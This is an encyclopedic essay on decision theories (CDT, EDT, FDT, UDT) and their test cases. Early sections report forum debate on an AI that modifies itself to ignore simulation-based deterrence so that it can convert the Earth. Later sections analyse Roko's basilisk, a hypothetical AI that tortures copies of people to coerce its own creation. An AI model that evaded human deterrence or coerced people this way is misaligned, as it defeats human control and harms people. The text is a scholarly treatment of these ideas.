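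By 2012, Nelson's *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* had added problems on the human side. Simulating a hostile AI might cost too much or break ethical rules, or the AI might escape. There was also a "credibility gap", because people who had safely reached the friendly future might not bother to keep the promise. They would gain nothing by keeping it, as the rogue AI they had wanted to deter would never have existed in their world.

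Readers of an internet forum discussed the proposal in 2010. One said that her answer to any such threat would be "Bring on the torture!", since a copy who shared her goals would gladly suffer to help the original win. Another replied that Nelson's AI is different because it wants only to complete C. A calculation inside a simulation still takes place on real hardware, so switching off the copy would deprive the AI of something it values. The same isn't true of an AI that wants as many real paperclips as possible. If it is in a simulation, it may think that nothing it does affects the number of real paperclips, so it has no reason to hold back.

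Others doubted that anyone could copy the right AI, given how many calculations a rogue AI might want to do. A supporter answered that simulating a random sample would be enough, as long as each AI thought it might be in the sample. A sceptic replied that the range of possible goals was so large that an AI's chance of being in the sample would stay low. They also disagreed about whether a very intelligent AI would notice flaws in a simulation. One participant pointed out that an AI that had only lived in a simulation wouldn't know how much detail to expect from reality.

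### An AI that makes itself deaf to threats

A further objection was that the AI could change itself so that it couldn't understand such threats, before it looked at the outside world. Anyone who simulated it would then find that the copy had already become deaf to them. One commenter worked out when this would benefit the AI. Let Pb be its chance of completing C if it converts the Earth, Pg its chance if it leaves the Earth alone, and Pn the probability that it is not in a simulation. An AI that makes itself deaf always converts the Earth. It succeeds with probability Pb if it is real, and never succeeds if it is simulated, so its overall chance is Pb × Pn. An AI that listens and complies has a chance of Pg. Deafness is therefore better when

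Pb × Pn > Pg.

The AI is deterred only if its credence in being simulated exceeds 1 − Pg/Pb. The table shows this threshold for an AI that would almost certainly succeed by converting the Earth.

| Pb | Pg | Credence in being simulated needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.989 | more than about 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | more than about 1% |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | more than about 9% |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | more than about 49% |

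An AI that could complete C almost as reliably without harming anyone is therefore easy to deter. Even so, the 0.01% credence from the earlier example would be too low in all of these cases.

An AI that understood the promise and ignored it would also have a chance of Pb × Pn, so the inequality doesn't show that deafness itself is an advantage. Deafness helps only if it changes what the simulators do. If they don't waste resources on copies that can't understand them, a deaf AI can be confident that it is real. Pn is then close to 1, and converting the Earth is better whenever Pb is noticeably higher than Pg.

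One participant in the discussion replied that the simulators could commit to running the copies and switching them off whether or not they expected the AI to be deaf. An AI that foresaw this would gain nothing by making itself deaf. Another participant agreed that deterrence would fail if every AI ignored all threats and counted every such simulation as a threat, but asked why anyone should expect either. Nelson's promise does include a reward, since a copy that spares humanity gets to finish its calculation.

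## Decision theories that respond to being modelled, 2006 to 2020

A copy can give a CDT agent a reason to comply only if the agent thinks it might be the copy. From 2006 onwards, several writers, most of them outside academic philosophy, proposed decision theories that can give agents a reason to comply even when they know they are not the copy. Under these theories, the reason can come from the predictor having a good model of how the agent decides, even if that model is only a page of notes.

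### One decision in two places

The computer scientist Gary Drescher argued in his book *Good and Real* (2006) that an agent can act for the sake of something the act doesn't cause. In 2009 Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out timeless decision theory (TDT) in 2010. *Functional Decision Theory*, by Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), presented functional decision theory (FDT).

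UDT combines two ideas, which Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. The first is to choose a policy before taking one's observations into account, which Gauthier recommended in 1994. The second is to treat a choice as the output of an algorithm that may be running in more than one place. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn arrived at the second idea independently. TDT uses it without the first, so a TDT agent still treats its observations as settled.

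Yudkowsky and Soares explain the second idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly, both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, yet anyone who reads one display can infer what the other shows. A predictor who works out what an agent's decision procedure will output is like the second calculator. Yudkowsky and Soares call this link subjunctive dependence. Not every correlation is a subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

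This distinction separates FDT from EDT. Suppose a lesion makes people love smoking and also causes a fatal cancer in 99% of those who have it, while only 1% of other people get the cancer. Smoking is harmless and worth $1,000 to the agent, and survival is worth $1,000,000. An EDT agent who treats its own smoking as evidence of the lesion doesn't smoke. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion contains no model of the agent's decision. Yudkowsky supported the distinction by imagining that someone offers a CDT agent two commitments in advance, to take one box and to refrain from smoking. The agent would accept the first, because it makes the box more likely to contain the million, and reject the second, because it wouldn't make cancer less likely.

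The smoking lesion is a weak case against EDT, however. If EDT agents never smoke, smoking can't be correlated with the lesion among them. And like Nozick's scholar, an agent who already feels the craving learns little more about whether it has the lesion by smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused" and include it for its historical importance.

### FDT's decision rule

An FDT agent starts with beliefs P, a map G of what depends on what, and observations x. Its rule is

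FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

E is the expected value and V is how good the outcome is. "Do" means setting one item on the map to a chosen value and changing only the items that depend on it. Here the agent sets the output of its own decision procedure. CDT's rule has nearly the same form, but a CDT agent sets its physical act instead and conditions on what it has observed.

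In Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The agent draws its map. The output of its decision procedure determines both its act and, with 99% reliability, the prediction. The prediction determines what is in the closed box.
2. It sets the output to "one box". The closed box is then full with probability 0.99, and the expected value is $990,000.
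3. It sets the output to "both boxes". The closed box is then full with probability 0.01, and the expected value is $11,000.
4. It compares the two figures and takes one box.

A CDT agent's causal graph can also show a correlation between its act and the prediction, but the agent considers changing only the act, and no arrow leads from the act back to the prediction. An FDT agent reasons that if its decision procedure had recommended something else, a competent predictor would have forecast something else. It doesn't need to believe that it sends a signal into the past.

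The figures are the same as an EDT agent's, but the two theories come apart when the agent can see the prediction's result. In Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second one only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. Suppose the agent sees the million. CDT and EDT agents both take everything, since that brings $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. An FDT agent leaves the $1,000. It is choosing what its procedure recommends on seeing two full boxes, and that recommendation affects whether it is likely to see them at all. If it would take the $1,000 on finding the second box empty, then

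- leaving the $1,000 when both are full is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010;
- taking it is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

The same reasoning leads an FDT agent to pay Parfit's driver after arriving home.

FDT's recommendation for the man in Damascus is also simpler. Suppose Death never makes a mistake and fleeing costs the equivalent of $1,000. An FDT agent accepts that Death will be wherever it goes, and stays to save the $1,000. On one way of applying CDT, the man ends up 50.05% confident that he will stay, the point at which both cities look equally good. He would then refuse to pay $1 for a truly random coin that would give him an even chance of escaping, because he calculates that he already has about that chance. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presented FDT to academic philosophers in the *Journal of Philosophy*, along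 with new counterexamples to CDT and EDT.

An agent that follows the policy its earlier beliefs recommend can still make full use of what it observes. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill gives the example of someone who used to think they preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. If the agent must do whatever was best according to its earlier beliefs, it should apparently disregard this experience and order avocado. Abram Demski, a decision theory researcher who commented on the draft, replied that the best policy by those earlier beliefs is to order whichever sandwich one turns out to like. Following the best policy differs from ordinary updating only when someone else's behaviour depends on what the agent would do in a situation that may not arise.

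### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov devised the hardest test of this approach in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a perfectly reliable and honest predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The agent must decide whether to pay after learning that the coin landed tails.

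| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Omega's predictions don't have to be perfect for paying to be the better policy. The sensitivity of the reward only has to exceed 0.01, because heads and tails are equally likely and the reward is 100 times the payment. A predictor that was right 50.5% of the time about both payers and refusers would be right at this threshold.

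A CDT agent who heard about the game before the toss would commit to paying. In Nesov's problem, the agent first hears of the game after losing, so it cannot commit in advance. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* states that the agent's decision changes nothing else in reality. Nesov also specified that the offer will never be repeated and that the coin lands tails in nearly all branches of a quantum universe, so the agent cannot take consolation in another version of itself collecting the $10,000. CDT and EDT agents both keep their $100. A UDT agent pays, and so does an FDT agent following the rule above, because neither lowers the probability of heads to zero on seeing tails.

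The argument for paying is that an agent should do what it would have wanted to commit to. An agent that always follows the best policy never needs contracts or rituals to bind itself, and has no reason to regret how it reasons. A symmetric version of the game strengthens this argument. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100 and then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other result. Agents who always pay finish $9,900 ahead, and agents who always refuse get nothing. But an agent in the symmetric game can pay in order to get money it will actually receive, if it thinks it would choose the same way on heads as on tails. In Nesov's game, the agent would receive the $10,000 only if the coin had landed the other way, and it knows that did not happen.

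LessWrong's page on the problem reports Yudkowsky's argument that most people would say yes if Omega were a regular part of life and often asked such questions. This is good evidence about which habit to acquire, but regular encounters would give even a selfish CDT agent a reason to build a record of paying, which Nesov's single offer does not. Nesov pointed out that the forum's slogan, that rationalists should win, could be a reason to refuse, since the person who pays has lost $100 and gained nothing.

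Defenders of paying also have to say which beliefs the agent should go back to. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* traces the ½ in the calculation to the time before Omega tossed the coin, when each result had that probability. But in Nesov's game, the agent had not yet heard of Omega at that point. The usual answer is that the agent should imagine knowing the rules of the game but not the result, though nobody was ever in that position.

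If the agent goes back further, to its beliefs before it met Omega, it has to consider other possible predictors. One of them, "No-mega", gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If No-mega is more than 0.495 times as likely as Omega's game, refusing is the better policy. An agent that has met Omega could dismiss No-mega as imaginary, but it would then be using what it has observed, and a critic can ask why it may use the meeting but not the result of the coin toss. This seems the most damaging argument against paying. It doesn't show that refusing is right, but it means that "choose the best policy" is undefined until someone specifies which beliefs to use in judging policies.

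### Predictors that use a correlate

FDT takes account of predictions made by modelling the agent's decision procedure, but not of mere correlations. MacAskill doubts that FDT can rely on this distinction. A predictor might forecast choices from the fact that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, or from a person's past behaviour. It might paint the transparent box in the person's favourite colour and expect them not to resist it. None of these methods involves running or representing the person's algorithm, so on the most natural reading FDT would recommend taking both boxes. He thinks most ways of predicting people are of this kind, so FDT would give up one-boxing in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it.

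The nationality example doesn't distinguish EDT from FDT. Someone who knows their own nationality already knows the forecast, so an EDT agent would take both boxes, as an FDT agent would. The same is true of the predictor who went by whether people grew up in a town. The two theories disagree only when the predictor relies on something the agent can't observe, such as an unknown gene.

MacAskill's next objection applies to those cases. Suppose a gene causes people to take one box and also, through an unthinking physical process, causes money to appear in that box. FDT counts this as a correlation and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose someone examines the gene, forecasts the choice and puts the money in. FDT's supporters would presumably want to take one box, although the gene has the same influence on the money as before. There could also be many intermediate cases, in which the person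 only partly understands what they are doing. MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny change somewhere along this series should reverse what it is rational to do.

Demski replied that every theory of this kind has such switching points. A CDT agent will also change its choice when a small change in the facts makes one causal possibility outweigh another. In an invented example, a predictor accurately models the decisions of one person in ten, and for everyone else relies on a gene that matches their choices 90% of the time. Nobody knows which method it used on them. An EDT agent counts both methods and finds a sensitivity of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. An FDT agent counts only the modelling, which gives 0.1. To comply, the FDT agent therefore needs a reward of more than 10 times what it would give up, whereas the EDT agent needs about 1.22 times. Both take one box at Newcomb's stakes.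 As the modelled share shrinks, the FDT agent's reason to comply weakens steadily, and it takes both boxes once the share drops below one in a thousand. This answers the complaint about sudden jumps, but not the one that nobody has said what counts as modelling.

On that second point, MacAskill imagined a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever an ordinary calculator would not, and omits it whenever an ordinary one would show it. The two machines run the same algorithm if the sign means "positive" abroad, but different algorithms if it means "negative". He concluded that there is no fact about which algorithm a physical process runs until someone interprets its outputs, and so no fact about what FDT recommends. Demski accepted that this is a serious obstacle, but answered that people who think minds are computations need such facts anyway, for instance to say whether an organism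 is suffering. He also conceded that FDT might recommend taking both boxes if the predictor uses very crude methods, and he didn't mind that result.

Soares answers that the predictor only has to reason correctly about the part of a person that makes the decision, which may be a short calculation that many people share. A predictor could easily foresee how many boxes someone will take while being unable to foresee what picture they will draw. Two strangers who recognise the same simple game and do the same arithmetic will make the same move, although they would draw quite different pictures. For FDT, a predictor that reaches the right answer by reasoning about the procedure has enough of a model and does not need a full simulation.

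A predictor who knows only that someone consistently follows FDT can forecast that they will take one box. This partly answers Aaronson's view that reliable prediction needs a second copy of the person. If someone instead chooses by the spelling of a childhood friend's name, the predictor has to know the name. Soares accepts that far more about a person affects their choice when they are still wavering between theories. MacAskill observes that nobody follows CDT, EDT or FDT from moment to moment, and that people rely on rough rules of thumb. Predicting from the theory alone therefore works better on an idealised agent, or a program built to follow one of these theories, than on most of the people a predictor might want to influence.

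### Bomb, and other objections to FDT

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case he calls Bomb. A person must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn them slowly to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the person and put a bomb in Left only if it predicted they would take Right. It makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. It left a note saying it had predicted Right, and the person can see the bomb. The person is the last one in the universe, so no one will predict them again.

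CDT and EDT recommend taking Right and paying the $100, while FDT recommends taking Left. An agent whose policy is to take Left on seeing a bomb burns only if the predictor errs, whereas an agent whose policy is to take Right almost always pays $100. Left is therefore the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must recommend the act with the best outcome when the agent is certain what each act will bring about, and FDT violates this requirement.

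Demski compared the complaint to a gambler calling a bet irrational after taking it at excellent odds and losing. Soares denied that FDT gives up a sure gain. He considered separately the cases where the predictor was right and where it was wrong. If it was right, "I take Left and there is a bomb" describes something impossible. If it was wrong, everyone agrees that the person should take Right. FDT reaches its advice by weighting the two cases by their probabilities. But a person who takes Left while looking at the bomb knows that the predictor was wrong. They can also still pay $100 and live, whereas a gambler can't withdraw a bet after seeing the result.

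Another commenter noticed that the story doesn't say what the simulated person saw. If the simulated person saw no bomb, they would have taken Left, so a real bomb shows that the predictor made a mistake, and a UDT agent would take Right like everyone else. If the simulated person did see a bomb, the person choosing can't be sure they aren't the simulated one. A purely selfish person would still take Right, since a simulated person whose existence ends at the moment of choice has nothing to lose. UDT can't represent this selfishness because it ranks whole histories of the world, with no marker for which person in them is "me". It therefore builds in the concern for the original person that Aaronson had to assume in his argument for one-boxing.

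The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejected FDT on wider grounds in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He had refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors turned it down. He calls FDT's advice in cases like transparent boxes and blackmail "insane", though he admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. His other objections don't depend on intuition.

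One objection is to the instruction to suppose that the decision procedure gives a different output. What a procedure outputs is a mathematical fact, so the agent must suppose something impossible for every option but one, as if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. When mathematicians suppose a falsehood, they accept whatever follows from it, and everything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT recommended both boxes, the closed box would be empty and would also hold a million. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has a correct map of what depends on its output, and they acknowledge that how to construct this map is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box", which involves no contradiction.

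Schwarz also disputes the claim that FDT agents do better. Among people who see a million in the transparent box, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more, and the same is true among people who see an empty box. FDT agents do better only if one also counts how often each kind of agent sees the million. Schwarz thinks it can make sense to count this, but he gives a case in which FDT seems to do worse by any measure. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and used FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children, and he has a worse life than a CDT agent would. A reader objected that the same reasoning must apply to the grandfather and every earlier ancestor, which makes the story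 impossible if the correlation is perfect. Schwarz answered that he had only supposed the correlation was likely.

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. Without this limit, critics could point to a world where everyone who believes in FDT is tortured, as *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) does, and anyone could invent a similar world against any theory. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't define fairness exactly. If someone punishes whoever acts the same way as a copy of an FDT agent, the penalty depends only on the act, yet FDT agents always lose.

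Both critics think one can keep what is attractive about FDT without accepting its verdicts. Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about others and has some pride, so that it wants to cooperate with a twin anyway. MacAskill would use CDT to assess characters as well as acts, and say that it is best to be someone who cooperates even where cooperating is the wrong act, much as Parfit said about keeping promises. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) describes the debate as an impasse and proposes treating these theories as theories of commitment. On that reading, a predictor's reward gives people a reason to become compliant before the forecast, and CDT agents accept that reason too.

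### When the better predictor loses

Drescher proposed a problem in which better prediction hurts the agent that has it, whereas in the cases so far it has only helped. The problem is now called "agent simulates predictor" and is the subject of *Example decision theory problem* on the Alignment Forum. It is Newcomb's problem, except that the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't simulate the agent, so it reasons at a high level from the facts that the agent follows UDT and can simulate the predictor in full.

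The agent runs its simulation and learns what the predictor forecast. It treats the forecast as a fact that its choice can't alter, so taking both boxes looks better by $1,000. The predictor can follow this reasoning without any simulation, so it leaves the closed box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't work out the forecast would have taken one box and received $1 million. Demski mentions such problems as evidence that agents following theories like FDT take both boxes more often than he would like.

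The agent would do better to settle on one box before running the simulation, or to ignore the result. Under UDT, an agent chooses a policy before taking account of what it observes. But here the agent calculated the forecast itself, so UDT would also have to require it to choose a policy before taking account of its own calculations. An agent can't put off all calculation until it has chosen a policy, because choosing one takes calculation.

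In 2011, Vladimir Slepnev described a game in which the stronger predictor does badly despite predicting perfectly. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Soares and Fallenstein consider a human playing against a UDT agent that can fully simulate the human. The human knows little about UDT except that it predicts very well, so the human writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and choose its best reply. The agent does so by writing 1, which earns it $1 and the human $9.

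| Human writes | Reply of a predictor that adapts | Payoffs (human, predictor) | Payoffs if the predictor always writes 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | $3, $7 | $3, $5 |
| 5 | 5 | $5, $5 | $5, $5 |
| 9 | 1 | $9, $1 | $0, $0 |

If the human has already decided on 9, the predictor earns a dollar by writing 1 and nothing by writing any higher number. This puts the predictor at a disadvantage, because the human can count on it to adapt without having to simulate it. If the predictor had committed to writing 5 and the human knew this, the human's best number would also be 5. But the human has to learn of the commitment before choosing. A human who still believes that the predictor will adapt writes 9, and both get nothing.

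Slepnev's predictor sees exactly what the human will do but has no influence over it, because the human expects the predictor to give way. Newcomb's being avoids this weakness because it fills the box by a fixed rule and doesn't try to get the best outcome for itself from each person it predicts.

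## Roko's basilisk and threats by predictors, 2010 to 2026

In Slepnev's game, the predictor does badly because it always makes its best reply. Someone who always makes their best reply to a threat is vulnerable for the same reason. They will give in whenever the threatened harm is worse than giving in, so anyone who can predict this has a reason to threaten them. Most threats are sent as messages, but an acausal threat involves no message and affects its target only because the target predicts that somebody would carry it out.

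The best-known acausal threat is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that the user Roko posted on LessWrong on 23 July 2010. He described a future AI that would torture people who had imagined it but had not worked to create it. According to Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, the thought experiment is named after a legendary reptile whose glance kills, because just hearing the argument supposedly puts a person at risk.

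### Roko's argument

Roko imagined a superintelligence that pursues what Yudkowsky called humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had made more moral progress. The argument has six steps:

1. The superintelligence would do so much good that it would want to have existed sooner.
2. Some people foresaw it and could have helped to create it.
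3. It can model those people well enough to know whether they helped and how they would respond to a threat.
4. It commits itself to punishing those who foresaw it and did not help, perhaps by torturing copies of them.
5. Those people can predict this commitment.
6. They therefore help, to avoid the punishment, and the superintelligence exists sooner.

According to LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, Roko was using TDT to argue against giving an AI this goal, not to argue that people should obey.

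If the AI in the story really would punish people for failing to help it, even a CDT agent would have a reason to help, just as it has a reason to obey a law. The punishment comes after the choice, so failing to help would cause it.

The AI's reasoning is unusual because, by the time it can punish anyone, it has already received all the help it will ever get in being created. It is in the position of the chooser in Newcomb's problem, and the people who foresaw it are in the position of the being. Punishing them uses up resources, just as leaving the $1,000 gives up money, and benefits the AI only if they correctly forecast that it would punish them. The inequality from Newcomb's problem therefore applies to the AI. It has a reason to punish only if the value of a person's help, multiplied by the sensitivity of that help to the AI's policy, exceeds the value of the resources punishing would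 use. Sensitivity is the probability that the person helps if the AI would punish minus the probability that they help if it would not.

### What happened on LessWrong

Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, called Roko an idiot, deleted his post and banned discussion of the subject for about five years. He didn't think the argument worked, but he worried that some variant might, and Roko had mentioned someone having nightmares about it. Roko later wrote that he wished he had never learned about these ideas.

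The RationalWiki article *Roko's basilisk* quotes later comments by Yudkowsky, in which he called the deletion "a huge mistake". He said the probability that a friendly AI would torture people for not helping was about zero, and that if he had expected a design to do this, he would have built a different AI.

The ban made the argument famous and left outsiders to reconstruct it from fragments. In 2014, Slate called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". The blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* repeats Slate's claim that Yudkowsky said Roko had given several users nightmares and driven them to the point of breakdown. Roko's own post provides some evidence of the nightmares, but the evidence of breakdowns is weaker, and later accounts treated the reports of panic as exaggerated.

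In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015), Rob Bensinger denied a second legend, that LessWrong's users generally believed the argument. The Alignment Forum page also says that most users rejected it. Both accounts come from within the community, which had reason to play the episode down.

Roko's basilisk has frightened some people. One LessWrong user recently described a lasting fear of it and asked for a reason to stop worrying. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Ziz LaSota, after whom a small group called the "Zizians" is named, had been preoccupied with it. LaSota had written of coming to believe that a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture anyone who persisted in trying to save the world. This is nearly the reverse of Roko's threat, in which an AI would punish people for failing to help.

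### Whether the AI would follow through

Commenters on LessWrong objected that the AI would have no reason to punish anyone once it existed. This objection succeeds if the AI follows CDT, because punishing people can't change what they did. But an AI that follows TDT or FDT would pay Parfit's driver after getting home, and it might likewise carry out a punishment if a policy of punishing had led people to create it sooner.

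Soares and Fallenstein show that an AI that begins with CDT has reason to rewrite itself, but only to do better in problems that begin after the change. It would still ignore predictions made before then. People decide whether to help create the AI before it can rewrite itself, so an AI that started with CDT would never acquire a motive to punish those who chose not to help. A worried participant in the recent discussions suggested that a superintelligence might want to exist in as many possible worlds as it could. A CDT agent with that goal would still see that torturing someone in this world does not create it in any other.

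The AI would also have to be willing to torture people, which is hard to reconcile with the benevolence Roko gave it. People who still fear the basilisk usually replace it with an AI that has some arbitrary goal and wants to exist to achieve it. This removes the inconsistency, but the AI would no longer do the good that Roko's would, so fear would be the only reason to build it. Another participant pointed out that this fear would motivate people only if they expected others to build such an AI. People would first have to coordinate on creating an AI that tortures those who didn't help, even though they could build one that doesn't.

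### Whether people can predict its policy

Even an FDT agent gains nothing by punishing people if their help doesn't depend on what it would really do. Suppose someone reads Roko's post and guesses that there is a 1% chance of such an AI. If they would have made the same guess whether or not the eventual AI was going to punish anyone, its policy doesn't affect how much they help. The AI can then benefit from whatever help they gave out of fear without using resources to torture anyone. Yudkowsky argued along these lines that a successful threat would require knowledge of the future AI that people don't have.

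One could reply that people only need to understand the part of the AI's reasoning that makes the decision, as Soares argued about Newcomb's predictor, and that Roko's argument is short enough for a person to follow. But a superintelligence could work through Roko's argument, see what a human would conclude from it, and then decide on grounds that no human has thought of. People would then have predicted part of its reasoning but not its decision.

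People's forecasts might not need to be very sensitive to the AI's real policy for punishment to be worthwhile. If the AI loses a millionth as much by punishing someone as it would have gained from their help, a sensitivity above one in a million is enough. The objection therefore holds only if people's forecasts are almost entirely unconnected with the AI's real policy. That seems likely, because nobody has any information about a particular superintelligence's decisions, and guesses made in ignorance would be the same whichever superintelligence came to exist. This is the strongest objection to Roko's argument because it applies to an AI with any goal and any decision theory.

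### Punishing a copy

An AI can't harm people who died before it existed, so it would have to punish copies of them. It might have to build those copies from only their messages, photographs and forum posts. Many different people could have left the same records, so a copy that fits the records could still respond to a threat differently from the original. Even if the copy were exact, someone who regards it as another person would have no selfish reason to fear its suffering, though they might pity it. These objections don't apply to people who are still alive when the AI arrives.

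The threat is harder to dismiss for someone who might already be a copy. The forum post *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* describes a version without an acausal threat. A person asks whether they should do everything they can to create an observer who is asking the same question and who will suffer if the answer is no. The person may already be such an observer, in which case they will suffer if they answer no. As with Dr. Evil, a CDT agent could accept this as a reason to comply.

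The post then argues that being such an observer is likely. In the ordinary world, perhaps one person in 10,000 ever asks this question. In a world where people who answered yes have filled the universe with simulations, nearly every observer asks it. Finding oneself asking the question therefore favours the simulated world by 10,000 to 1. Someone who had given that world a probability of one in a million should raise it to

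0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.999999 × 0.0001) ≈ 1%.

This calculation assumes that people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all observers. The poster admits that this would favour any hypothesis on which most observers share one's exact thoughts, and that it may lead to solipsism. The poster also considers counting exactly one observer in each world as oneself, in which case asking the question favours neither world. One can just as easily imagine a universe full of simulated people who will suffer if they answer yes, and the evidence would favour that universe by the same 10,000 to 1.

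### Punishers with opposite demands

The same problem arises for Roko's original AI, because other possible AIs might punish people for helping it. Let p₁ be the probability that an AI will punish a person for not helping, and p₂ the probability that an AI will punish them for helping. If both punishments are equally bad, helping pays only when

(p₁ − p₂) × R > c,

where R is the harm and c is the cost of helping. Suppose R is 10,000 times c and p₁ is 0.1%. If p₂ is zero, the left side is 10c and the person should help. If p₂ is 0.095%, it is only 0.5c and they should not.

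Defenders of Roko's argument reply that p₁ must be larger, because an AI with almost any goal would want to exist and hardly any would want not to. They add that people are most likely to act on Roko's version because it is the one they have heard of. But an AI that wants to exist would also prefer that people had not helped rival AIs with incompatible goals, and a person working on AI today can't tell which AI the work will bring about. A benevolent AI might also want to discourage people from giving in to threats.

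This resembles a standard objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite and what they give up is finite. The objection is that other gods might punish that belief. The anthropologist Beth Singler compares the basilisk to Pascal's wager in the title of *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), which treats the basilisk as an example of implicit religion, a secular commitment that takes a religious form.

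The objection shows that a person would have to know which of two guessed probabilities is larger, and by how much. It doesn't show that they are equal, which would be a remarkable coincidence. If the imagined punishment can be arbitrarily bad, even a tiny difference between them could justify any sacrifice. But that is a general problem with multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms, and it gives no reason to think that p₁ is larger.

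### Three kinds of blackmail

Yudkowsky also argued that rational agents ignore blackmail, so nobody who can predict them has a reason to blackmail them. Three blackmail problems show how far this is true.

In mechanical blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares describe, a blackmailer has written a program to publish information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. Once she starts the program, she can't stop it. It stops only if the agent pays her $1,000 within 24 hours. She predicts the agent perfectly and starts the program only if she expects the agent to pay. The agent receives a letter saying the program is running.

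CDT and EDT agents both pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer targets them because she knows they will pay. Before the letter came, either agent would have paid for a way to commit to refusing. An FDT agent refuses without having to commit in advance. It reasons that if its decision procedure led it to pay, it would receive the letter and lose $1,000, but if the procedure leads it to refuse, the blackmailer doesn't start the program.

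Whether an FDT agent pays a fallible blackmailer depends on her error rate. If she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse, refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 payment, so the agent refuses. It refuses even after receiving the letter, when it knows that she was wrong about it and that it is about to lose $1,000,000. MacAskill found this kind of choice unacceptable in Bomb. If her error rate is above 0.1%, the agent pays. (The paper's example of such a rate is 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average, so it is probably a slip for 0.11%.) FDT therefore recommends ignoring blackmail only from someone who rarely threatens people who would refuse.

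In evidential blackmail, a problem Soares and Fallenstein published in 2015, a researcher asks an AI for money without threatening it. The AI trades shares and believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The researcher, who is honest and can predict the AI perfectly from its source code, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then asks for $100 million if and only if either there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI will refuse. The researcher explains this rule in the request.

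An EDT agent pays because, given that it has received the message, paying means there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while refusing means there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. A CDT agent refuses because paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. On average, agents that refuse lose much less.

| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
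| Pay if asked | Message arrives, loses $100 million | No message, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse if asked | No message, loses nothing | Message arrives, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

XOR blackmail has the same structure. Levinstein and Soares used it in 2020 as a counterexample to EDT. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would cost $1,000,000. An honest predictor sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if either the house has termites or the owner will pay, but not both. This "exclusive or" (XOR) condition gives the problem its name. An EDT agent pays because paying is evidence that the house has no termites. In the smoking problem, an agent that knew its own inclinations could avoid this mistake, but here an EDT agent pays even if it was already nearly sure that it would.

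CDT and FDT agents both refuse, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. A CDT agent with termites thinks it would still have received the letter and still have termites, so the perfect predictor would have been wrong. An FDT agent thinks the letter would never have come.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical blackmail | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| Evidential blackmail | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
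| XOR blackmail | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |

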